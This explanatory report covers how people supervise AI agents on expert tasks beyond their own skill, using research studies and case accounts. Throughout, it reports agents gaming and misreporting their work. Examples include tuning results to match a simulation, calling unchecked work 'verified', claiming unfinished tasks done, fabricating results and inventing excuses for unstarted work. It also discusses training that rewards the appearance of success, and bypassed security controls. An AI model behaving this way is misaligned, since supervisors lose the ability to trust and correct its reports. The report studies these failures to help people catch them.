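# Supervising AI Agents on Expert Work the Supervisor Cannot Do

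## What it means to supervise work you cannot do yourself

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. People now give agents work that used to need a specialist, including software development, data analysis, scientific calculation and legal drafting. The supervisor is the person who sets the task, accepts or rejects the result, and is responsible for it. Supervisors often could not have done the work themselves. On what grounds can they accept it?

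### Agents, harnesses and the length of a leash

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it can take actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages to other agents. The model itself only produces output. Separate software, called the harness, turns that output into actions and keeps track of the task between calls to the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists eight components of a harness, including planning, memory and tool interfaces. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), citing the product's own documentation, describes Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, as a harness with the model Claude inside it.

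The harness matters to supervisors because it contains the standing rules. A sandbox sets a boundary that the software enforces, and permissions determine which actions inside that boundary the agent may take without asking. Either can fail while the other still works.

The time an agent works before a person steps in varies widely. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, measured from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. One turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026. That threshold had been under 25 minutes the previous autumn, and Anthropic saw it fall slightly after January. A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted actions instead. Across some 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, each human prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes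 over a hundred, with about 2,400 words of output. A typical session has about four such turns, so a supervisor who read all the output would read nearly 10,000 words.

Heavy users give agents far more work than typical users do. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work done in a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Outside the company, roughly two thirds of users never ran two agents at once in the week studied. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft of a paper, with no research advice from anyone.

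People give agents shorter tasks when mistakes would do more damage. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small tasks on production software, ones that took a minute or less, and saved 20-minute runs for prototypes. But a short run does not guarantee much human attention. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from GitHub's Copilot agent and found that 58% went from start to finish with no human intervention.

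The research organisation METR publishes "time horizons" for AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert, and gives the length at which an agent should succeed with a stated reliability, such as half the time. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean five hours of unattended work, and the agent may need only a few minutes. This gap is awkward for supervisors because a day's worth of expert work can arrive before lunch, and somebody has to decide whether it is any good.

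### How common it is to work outside one's occupation

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that people take on work from outside their occupation in 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use. For this figure it cites OpenAI's July 27 announcement, *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which is based on the report *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026).

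Chin and Richmond took a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users in eight occupation groups. A model matched each message to an activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and the researchers compared that activity with the sender's stated job. They classed 61.5% of messages as generic, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. Another 21.8% fell within the sender's occupation, and 16.8% fell within a different one. Among the non-generic messages, the share from a different occupation was 43.5%. It was higher in customer experience (77%), design (75%) and legal work (56%).

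The number is real, but it measures something narrower than the sentence that made it familiar suggests. It counts messages to a chatbot, not tasks given to an agent, and someone who asks about a task isn't necessarily taking it on. Chin and Richmond say they cannot see whether anyone used the output, whether the user could have managed without AI, or whether a specialist reviewed the result. Occupation is also a rough measure of ability. A designer who asks for a slogan is working outside their occupation but may write good slogans, while an engineer who asks about an unfamiliar branch of engineering may be badly out of their depth without leaving their occupation.

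The evidence on agents proper is more about how large the work is than how far it is from the user's training. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These are a model's estimates on a small sample of accounts, and Codex users were a minority. Only 17.3% of people on organisational accounts and fewer than 1% of those on individual accounts had used it in the preceding 28 days. In Claude Code, writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic found that the fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and law.

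These figures show that the conditions for being responsible for work you could not have done yourself have become common, though none of them measures how many people are in that position.

### Three positions of the supervisor

"Work you cannot do yourself" covers situations that call for quite different kinds of supervision.

In the mildest case, the supervisor could do the work, but only slowly. Suppose a historian has an agent transcribe 400 pages of parish registers. She reads the handwriting well and could finish the job herself in a month or two, but she doesn't have the time. She can still compare any page of the transcription with the original and know whether it is right.

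Other supervisors can follow the work but could not produce it in any reasonable time. Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and catches the unusual case that the script mishandles at the month-end close. He can do this because he knows what the script has to do and recognises a wrong total.

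Supervision is hardest when the supervisor cannot judge even the result. For example, the owner of a small firm asks an agent to review a supply contract under foreign law and receives four clear, well-organised pages. She cannot tell from reading them whether the agent missed the one clause that matters.

A person's position depends on the task. In another of Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. A single job can also put someone in more than one position. The accountant can judge the totals, but he cannot tell whether his script stores its passwords safely. People may also misjudge their position, because they need some knowledge of a field to recognize what they don't know about it.

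### When checking is easier than producing

The accountant's position is tenable because a result can be much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but someone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can confirm it in half a minute without knowing how it was found. Much practical work is somewhat like this. A supervisor can see whether a program opens a file, or whether a new calculation matches a test oracle, meaning a source of known right answers. Such checks are unusually common in software, which Johnston and colleagues call a domain where AI outputs are comparatively easy to verify.

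The advantage of checking over producing disappears when the result does not contain the evidence that it is right. Suppose an agent reports that no earlier study has tested a certain drug combination. A single counterexample would refute the claim, but confirming it means repeating the literature search. Or suppose the agent reports an average. The calculation may be correct but use the wrong data. To find that error, the checker has to go back through the choices behind the number and know which ones a competent analyst would question. Checking then takes much the same skill as doing the work, and sometimes more patience, because the checker has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning from a long record.

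### Visible and silent failure

A visible failure is obvious because the program stops, an error message appears, or the promised file is missing. A silent failure is wrong or incomplete work that the agent delivers as finished, with no error message or warning.

Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent what share of 1,000 patients recovered after a new treatment, and the follow-up entry is blank for 200 of them. If the script stops at the first blank and prints an error, the manager can see that something is wrong without knowing any statistics. But the script may instead drop the incomplete records, as much statistical software does by default. It then runs without an error and correctly calculates that 720 of the remaining 800 patients recovered, so the agent reports a 90% recovery rate with a neat chart. If patients who were doing badly tended to stop coming, and only 80 of the missing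 200 recovered, the true rate is 800 in 1,000, or 80%.

Ma and colleagues based a study on a real failure of this sort. They asked 20 professionals to use an AI agent to build, in half an hour, a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset had no column recording who had left, as the written brief pointed out. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing column from other data, such as hours spent in meetings, and then trained a model to predict it from those same data. Such a model mostly recovers the rule the agent invented. The agent reported an accuracy of about 90% or more, but this figure didn't measure how well the model predicted real departures. Of the 20 notebooks that participants handed in, 15 presented a trained model, and 11 of those contained the circular reasoning. The researchers chose the task because it provokes this error, so the result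 doesn't estimate how often agents fail in general. It does show how easily people can accept a complete-looking result even when their instructions have pointed out the missing data.

Statistics on how well agents do also count some silent failures as successes. In sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success 29% of the time, against 34% for people in software jobs. The small gap is good news for anyone directing work outside their training, but verified success means that a model judged the session successful from its transcript and found at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, saved changes or explicit confirmation from the user. A clinic manager's session could therefore count if she confirmed that she was happy with her 90%, even if the figure was wrong.

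### Supervision as a loop

Long before language models, people supervised machines they could not imitate. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a model of human supervisory control for systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) summarises it in five stages. The supervisor first plans, setting the goals, constraints and overall strategy, and then teaches, turning the plan into instructions the machine can execute. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and intervenes if it needs new instructions or more direct control. An intervention can lead back to teaching. Afterwards, the supervisor learns from what happened and uses those lessons in the next plan.

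Park and colleagues wanted to know whether this still fits when the machine decides how to do the job. They watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes with their usual coding agents on tasks from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they had supervised the agents. They derived seven stages of supervision from the diagrams and recordings.

| Sheridan | Park and colleagues | What changed |
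|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | The written plan now serves as the first instruction as well |
| Teach | Teach | Only corrections remain here, after the developer has found a problem |
| Monitor | Monitor, Wait, Review | Developers leave long runs alone, and judge finished work separately |
| Intervene | Teach or Manual Fix | Developers either redirect the agent or make the correction themselves |
| Learn | Update Assets | Lessons go into files that guide the agent in later tasks |

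Sheridan separated planning from teaching because an autopilot needs commands in a form it can execute. A coding agent acts on ordinary prose, so developers can do both at once. "I did planning, and the planning itself was the teaching," one developer said. Waiting is a separate stage because developers did not monitor the agent during it. Some planned the next task, and one watched YouTube. Review is also separate because some mismatches only show once the work is complete. The agent guesses at what the plan leaves out, and the developer discovers the guesses at the end. The developer then sends the work back to the agent for correction or repairs it by hand, and reviews it again until satisfied.

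The researchers had shown participants Sheridan's model before asking for the diagrams, so some of the resemblance may come from the method. They then used the seven stages to sort developers' discussions on Reddit. In a first batch of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 were about review, 73 about watching the agent work, and only 40 about fixing things by hand. These counts measure what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time, but they suggest that the difficulty comes at the end of the run.

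A more important limit for anyone supervising outside their field is that Park and colleagues admitted only people with at least three years' experience, so that they could judge an agent's output critically. The seven stages therefore describe supervisors who could mostly do the work themselves, like the historian with her registers. Supervisors who can't do the work cannot do Manual Fix. In Teach, they can only report symptoms, which works for a button that does nothing but not for a wrong assumption that nobody has noticed. For the owner with her foreign contract, Review may mean only reading a document and finding it persuasive. Planning is affected least, since a person can often say what a good result must do without knowing how to achieve it.

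Everything after Review also depends on somebody noticing a problem. The clinic manager who accepts her 90% figure doesn't send a correction or repair anything. She may well save the script, in which case the agent will drop the incomplete records again next quarter.

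## How an agent's work goes wrong without an alarm

The clinic manager's 90% had a single cause, a default setting in a short script. A project that runs for days can go wrong in many more places, and one fault can hide another. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through such a project, a research calculation in his own field, quantum field theory. His unusually detailed account, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes what the agent got wrong and how he found out.

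### A physics paper in two weeks

When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of this spray, and physicists try to predict how often each value should occur. At a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations give nonsense, and Schwartz wanted a correct prediction there. He picked the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself, as he would when choosing one for a second-year graduate student whose every step he needs to check. He was in the same position as the historian with her parish registers, and he estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone.

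He gave Claude only written instructions, never edited a file and never pasted in his own calculations. Every leading model he tried had failed when asked for the whole paper in a single prompt. So he asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for a plan each, had the models merge their plans, and had Claude divide the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a summary file for each task that it could look up later, so it didn't have to keep everything in context. The first pass took about two and a half hours. Claude had a 20-page draft after three days. After two weeks and more than 110 drafts, it had a finished paper with a new theorem, which other physicists are now using.

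Claude's earliest error was to say it was ready for Stage 2 after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in Stage 1. When Schwartz pointed out that half the tasks were missing, Claude agreed at once. Later it tried to merge two tasks into one. Anyone with the plan could have caught both errors without knowing physics, but only because the plan listed the tasks.

By December 22 the draft looked professional, and the theoretical curves agreed with a computer simulation. When Schwartz read it carefully, a term containing the logarithm of 3 seemed off to him. He pressed the point, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched, instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. Agreement between a theory and a simulation is normally good evidence because the two come from separate calculations. It is no longer evidence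 once somebody has tuned one to fit the other, but the plot looks the same either way. Schwartz caught this because he knew the subject well enough to question the logarithm term.

Schwartz then asked for a plot with an uncertainty band, the shaded region that shows how far a prediction might be off. The band was supposed to combine three standard sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one because it judged the effect too large, then adjusted the curve because it didn't think it was smooth enough. When Schwartz asked Claude to look for mistakes, it no longer found any. He became suspicious because the plot looked too good. A layperson would probably have taken the smoothness as a sign of quality.

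Claude also wrote "verified" where it had checked nothing. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to the expected simpler ones, it produced verification documents containing coefficients that weren't in the paper. Instead of giving a derivation, it cited a "standard SCET consistency condition" (SCET is the theory that the calculation used). A patient outsider could have noticed that the coefficients didn't match, but it took a physicist to know that the consistency condition proved nothing.

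The most serious error came at the start, in the factorization formula the paper rested on. The formula splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately, and Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. It looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't spot the problem right away. He needed hours to establish that the formula was wrong, and then a couple of sentences to get it fixed. He also had to tell Claude which standard cross-checks to run, and each one exposed more bugs. Claude knew what he meant and ran each check in about five minutes, where a student might have needed two weeks. A supervisor who couldn't name the checks would not have benefited from that speed.

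This is one project with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and the list includes only the faults Schwartz found.

### Five kinds of silent failure

Similar faults occur in quite different kinds of work. It helps to sort them by what a supervisor would have to compare to notice them.

The simplest failure of this kind is unfinished work reported as finished. The agent writes its own completion report, and nothing ensures that the report matches the files. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which can do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote async versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The agent's report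 described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, cites a more extreme case, in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks and none of the claims held up when somebody checked them. A supervisor can catch this kind of failure by comparing the report with what she asked for, and then with what the agent actually produced.

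Invented or adjusted results are harder to detect because there may be no real result to compare them with. A language model can write "I ran the calculation and obtained 4.2" without having run anything. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched stored model answers for such statements and flagged 26 answers. Two domain experts read the full records and confirmed that ten were fabricated. Because the search looked only for certain wordings, it shows that the behaviour exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

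An agent can also mix fabricated claims with accurate work. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was helping to prepare the paper *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). It produced correct tables from the result files, but also made three unsupported claims about the study itself, including a wrong account of what one of the study's scripts was for. The author noticed inconsistencies, checked the source documents and confronted the model, which answered, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." Because the tables were correct, spot-checking them would have made the false claims more believable.

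An agent can change a definition or metric without saying so, and every number it reports can still be genuine. The agent in Ma and colleagues' study did this when it made up a column for who had left the company and then predicted that column. The problem can be subtler in research papers. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, along directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

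*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) searched the agents' files for the source of 211 results reported in a sample of their papers. Of these, 53 had no proper support, and 47 of the 53 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run rather than fabrications. For instance, a standard deviation was reported as a mean, or the result of a single run as the average of several. Long projects leave thousands of similar values in similar files, so an agent can easily report the wrong one without intending to. A supervisor who searches the files for a suspicious number will therefore usually find it and be wrongly reassured. In this sample, a supervisor relying on such a search would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed values.

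The finished document gives a supervisor little help in spotting problems that raised no alarm. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI classifier could detect metric misuse, where a research system reports whichever measures make its results look best. The classifier was right 49% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 73.5% of the time when also given the logs and code.

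An early error that all the later work inherited nearly ruined Schwartz's paper. Agents on long projects read their own earlier summaries and build on them, so a wrong formula in one file becomes an assumption in the next twenty. Greenblatt had agents build a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the text of each question gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a well-formatted sample and said nothing was wrong. Anyone who went on to test models on those questions would have got clean but meaningless scores. Comparing one part of such a project with another doesn't reveal the error, because the parts agree, so somebody has to question the early work they all rely on.

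Finally, an agent may succeed at the stated task by means its supervisor would not have accepted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) retells a Reddit user's account of a customer-support agent. The user's team judged the agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and it began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were gone. The speed figure was accurate, but it did not measure whether customers had been helped.

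In research, the equivalent is picking the result after seeing the scores. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 study called InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Disclosure matters in such cases, and under the scoring rules of *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity for AI research systems, an agent commits fabrication if it uses the test answers to tune its model without saying so.

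Agents sometimes report their own work honestly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and all the code from two research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them for negative findings. Of 11 people asked, 7 had expected the agent to cherry-pick. Two projects can't establish a rate, but they show that long unsupervised research can end in an honest report.

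### What users notice and report

Mittal and colleagues made the broadest attempt to catalogue these problems from the user's side. They collected 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models. A language-model classifier found 4,367 posts describing 6,623 separate failures. The researchers were studying how agents behave when given a task, so they excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They identified 23 types of failure in seven groups.

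| Group | Share of reported failures | Most common type in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions the agent never took (10.3%) |
| Overstepping or misjudging authority | 15.7% | Working on things outside the task (7.5%) |
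| Social conduct | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The only type in its group |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | The only type in its group |

The most common complaint, an agent going round in circles, is easy to notice. Misrepresentation and passing the check while missing the point, the two groups closest to silent failure, make up about 19% of the reports. That share doesn't show that silent failures are the smaller problem, because nobody posts about a failure they haven't noticed. Mittal and colleagues say they used Reddit to find out which types of failure exist, not how common they are. People also tend to post when something unusual or infuriating has happened, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running models at home. The classifier also missed roughly a third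 of the failures that human readers found.

A survey of 73 experienced users came closer to measuring how often the types occur. Each user read short scenarios illustrating five of the types and said whether the same thing had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The types rated more serious were generally also rated harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). These included bypassing a security control and reporting actions that never happened. Only 5 of 17 respondents had experienced a bypassed control, while 15 of 17 had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence. The low figure may mean that agents rarely bypass controls or that users rarely find out, and the survey data aren't enough to determine which.

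Memory was also a poor guide to these failures. Only 36 of the 73 respondents could describe a specific one before they saw any scenarios. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it recognised it from experience. The ranking of failure types on Reddit was unrelated to the ranking in the survey. The survey figures are also rough, because each type received only 14 to 17 ratings, and these came from frequent users, nearly half of whom were software engineers. All these numbers probably understate how common silent failures are for someone supervising work outside their field, because the people who supplied them were better placed than most to notice.

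### Does training reward the appearance of success?

Most of the faults in Schwartz's project made the work look better than it was, whereas random errors would presumably make it look worse about as often. Greenblatt thinks the cause is how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or another model, but it can only reward differences that it detects. If a task has a good automatic test, a model mostly has to do the job to score well. But on a task that is hard to check, a convincing description of thorough work, which takes less effort to produce, may score as well as the work itself.

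Suppose a model in training has to carry out ten analyses, and the grader can judge only seven of them from the write-up. The model gets no extra points for doing the other three. It may lose points if it attempts them and one visibly fails, and a penalty for length would discourage the attempt further. Over thousands of such tasks, training would favour a model that skips the analyses the grader can't judge and doesn't mention skipping them.

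Greenblatt saw something similar. Opus 4.5 tended to skip the trickier parts of a large task that were hard to check with a program, then deliver a long list of everything it had done, sometimes with check marks. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and compares it to motivated reasoning in people. He doesn't believe it involves deliberate sabotage or a coherent plan. He also found that AI reviewers often accepted the misleading write-ups. His evidence comes mainly from his own use of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he infers the cause from the behaviour.

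Lack of ability would explain some of this. An agent that doesn't understand why its dataset is useless can't warn anyone, and Greenblatt concedes that he can't say how much of the problem is inability in many of his examples. In one of Schwartz's clear cases of inability, none of the three models he used seemed to know how to apply MS-bar subtraction, a standard procedure. But when Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered straight away that it had not, so it could have said so in its report.

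The agents' confessions deserve some suspicion, however. Claude told Schwartz "I cheated", which sounds like an admission of motive, but Schwartz also found that, under pressure, Claude would give him whatever answer he seemed to want. Greenblatt likewise doubts that Opus 4.5 can observe its own reasons well enough for its explanations to mean much. An admission that half the tasks are missing is still useful because a supervisor can count them, but the supervisor has no similar way to check the agent's explanation of why they are missing.

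Context limits are a more mechanical explanation. A model can take in only so much text at once, about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Opus 4.5 and a million for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before it ran out of room. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, and Greenblatt credits most of that to the extra space. But Opus 4.6 also tended to stop early, at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, with plenty of room left. A lack of space also doesn't explain why the reports didn't mention the rush. Run length doesn't seem to explain the failures in the research papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied either. Papers that failed the integrity check came from much longer runs, with a median of 9.2 hours against 2.3, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the agent and the problem.

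Greenblatt gives agents enormous, loosely specified tasks and often lets teams of them run without supervision. On some kinds of task he saw cheating well over half the time. He expects much less of it in ordinary software work where a person stays closely involved, so his figure is not a good estimate for an office. How well his account applies to other supervisors depends on what graders could check during training, which may be very different from what the supervisor can check. The accountant who can't read Python benefits because programs are easy to test. The owner with her foreign contract may not have that advantage, because it is hard for anyone to grade whether a legal review missed something important.

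### What Greenblatt's critics said

Commenters on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagreed more about how alarming the behaviour is than about whether it occurs. An employee of an AI company, whom others address as Sam, accepted the description and wrote that he had probably underestimated the problem, but he thought the alarm was out of proportion. He argued that a few years ago people had reason to fear that models this capable would pursue hidden goals or strategically undermine oversight, and that current models don't. He added that they generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he was less certain that no current model takes steps to cover up its mistakes.

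Another reader objected that people in any large organisation often oversell their work and hide mistakes, and for similar reasons, since looking competent gets them hired and promoted. This reader considered agents no worse than staff and much easier to correct. Someone replied that people feel ashamed when a manager catches them and can lose their jobs, whereas an agent can't be held responsible for anything.

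The most useful of these claims for a supervisor is that agents admit problems when asked, but the evidence for it is mixed. Greenblatt got honest answers to pointed questions, such as whether the agent had actually converted the program to async. With his flawed dataset, he got an honest answer just by asking whether there were any issues. But when Schwartz asked Claude in general terms to look for mistakes, Claude reported none, even though the draft contained the doctored uncertainty band.

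One commenter also raised a worse case from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7. A version of another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would only cause delay. Sam replied that such examples came from various versions of the model, including early ones, and did not necessarily describe the final one.

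### The forecast so far

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both figures refer to work that is as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He thought the behaviour was very likely to persist on questions where experts often disagree.

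In its system card, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin. Greenblatt was sceptical because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also been favourable, and because Mythos Preview, much like its predecessors, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of his post. Commenters noted that the announcement claimed progress on many of the behaviours he had listed, and one said that, in their experience, the model left less of its work undone.

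*Into the Unknown* (Alfaqeeh et al., October 2026) provides a harder test, since open research problems resemble the tasks Greenblatt had in mind. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 and three open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed the integrity check on none of their 15 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4. Two OpenAI models, which the benchmark labels sol-5.6 and astra-6, passed on 6 and 11 respectively. When the judge compared papers with the code behind them, it found no mismatches for astra-6. The comparisons failed 28% of the time for Opus 5.5, and between 56% and 84% of the time for the six agents that never passed the integrity check.

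An AI judge made these decisions, so they depend on how strict the judge is. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a different judge, it ranked the groups of developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The benchmark also didn't include Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so it can't measure the change since Greenblatt wrote. A large reduction by April still looks plausible for the best agents, but virtual elimination doesn't, because the best of the nine agents failed on 4 of its 15 papers. An honest paper could also be a poor one, and none of the 135, including the 21 that passed, met all the conditions the scientists had set.

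## Written plans, milestones and limits on what the agent may do

Schwartz had a written plan of 102 tasks, so he could see that Claude had skipped half a stage. His instruction to work through that plan was a process constraint, a rule about how the work must be done rather than what the result must be. Such rules suit supervisors outside their field because they don't need to know physics to check whether an agent finished task 8 before starting task 15, or ran its tests before saving. Other rules limit what the agent can do at all, such as which files it can reach and which actions need permission.

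### A cosmology solver from outside the field

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026), Anthropic researcher Siddharth Mishra-Sharma explains how he used rules of this kind to have Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver, a standard tool in cosmology. Anthropic published his account in March.

A Boltzmann solver predicts the statistical pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, for a universe with given properties, such as its amount of dark matter. To do so, it calculates how light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter evolved together in the early universe.

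The two standard solvers are CLASS and CAMB. Mishra-Sharma wanted one that could also calculate how each prediction would change if the universe's properties were slightly different, which makes it much faster to fit a model to telescope data. He knew the science in outline but couldn't have written the program in a reasonable time. Expert groups had spent months or years on similar solvers with only some of CLASS's features. His position was roughly that of the accountant with his Python script.

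The first constraint was an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code keeps in the model's context so that the agent still has it after many hours of work. Mishra-Sharma set the main goals: to match all the features of CLASS, make the program differentiable and reach a stated accuracy. He then revised the plan with Claude until it seemed satisfactory. He didn't have to foresee everything, since an early version of the file also contains design decisions from a first attempt at the solver. A supervisor in his position can judge the goals in such a file but has to take many of the design decisions on trust.

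Mishra-Sharma set the accuracy target at agreement with CLASS to within 0.1% in the main scientific outputs, because CLASS and CAMB typically differ by about that much. It makes little sense to demand closer agreement from a third program when two written by experts differ by 0.1%, and a much looser target would let through errors that neither of them has. He could find the 0.1% figure without being able to solve the equations.

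A long project runs over many sessions, and each starts with no memory of the one before. Mishra-Sharma therefore had Claude keep a progress file, CHANGELOG.md. He recommends that such a file list the current status, completed tasks, accuracy at key points, known limitations and failed approaches. One sample entry records that Claude tried a method called Tsit5 on one set of equations, found the system "too stiff", and switched to Kvaerno5. (Equations are stiff when very fast and very slow changes occur together, which forces some methods to take impractically small steps.) Without the entry, Claude would probably have tried Tsit5 again in a later session. An earlier version of his guide, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), also recommends a rule that Claude read the current status and next steps at the start of each session, before writing any code.

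Claude also had to write and continuously run unit tests, small automatic checks of individual parts of the code, with CLASS as the reference. Mishra-Sharma suggests requiring the agent to run the tests before every commit, or saved version, and forbidding any commit that breaks a previously passing test. The commit history let him return to an earlier version if something went wrong, protected the work if the computing time ran out, and let him follow progress from his phone. He learned a surprising amount of the physics by reading the commits and looking up what he didn't recognise.

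The last constraint dealt with agents that stop early, which Mishra-Sharma calls "agentic laziness". In a "Ralph loop", whenever the agent claims to have finished, a small program sends it back to work with a prompt asking whether it really has. His sample command repeats the loop up to 20 times, or until the agent writes "DONE" to confirm 0.1% accuracy across the whole range of the parameters that describe the universe. Greenblatt's experience suggests why this helps, since Opus 4.5 usually admitted that work was unfinished when he asked.

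After a few days, during which he restarted the agent several times, the solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its main outputs. Zhou, Giovanetti and Liu (2026) report broadly the same agreement for ABCMB, a differentiable solver they published in February. His result is impressive for a supervisor who isn't a cosmologist, but the original target was 0.1%, and he doesn't claim that the solver reached it throughout.

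He reports that for a while Claude tested the program with only one set of parameters, so the program could have been badly wrong with any others without failing a test. Claude also confused gauge conventions, which are different ways of describing the same small ripples in space and matter, and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. The finished solver isn't fit for production use because in some conditions it doesn't match CLASS closely enough.

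### Milestones a non-specialist can accept or reject

A milestone is a part of the task with its own deliverable and a stated condition for accepting it. "Write the recombination module" (recombination is the period when the first atoms formed) would be a poor milestone for Mishra-Sharma, because he would receive several hundred lines of code he had no way to judge. "Produce a table of how many electrons were still free at each time, next to the values from CLASS" covers much the same work, but he could check it by comparing the two columns.

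The supervisor should therefore divide tasks according to what they can inspect, even though a specialist might divide them differently. They should also write the acceptance condition before the work starts, because someone who has just received a polished result will find it hard not to choose a condition that it meets.

The following conditions are invented, but they fit two cases from earlier in the report.

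| Step | Bad condition | Good condition |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the clinic's recovery rate | The agent delivers the rate with a clear chart | The agent sorts all 1,000 patients into recovered, not recovered and no follow-up entry. The counts add up to 1,000, and the agent states which patients the rate leaves out |
| Predict the background radiation's temperature pattern | The code is complete and all tests pass | For 50 sets of parameters that the supervisor chose and the agent can't change, the largest difference from CLASS is 0.1% |

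Under the bad condition, the clinic manager accepts the 90% rate. Under the good one, she receives the counts 720, 80 and 200, and sees that the rate leaves out a fifth of her patients. She may need a statistician to tell her what to do about them, but she now knows what to ask. For the solver, the bad condition lets the agent decide what the tests cover. The good one would have shown that the tests covered only a single point, and Mishra-Sharma could have taken a sensible range of parameters from published analyses.

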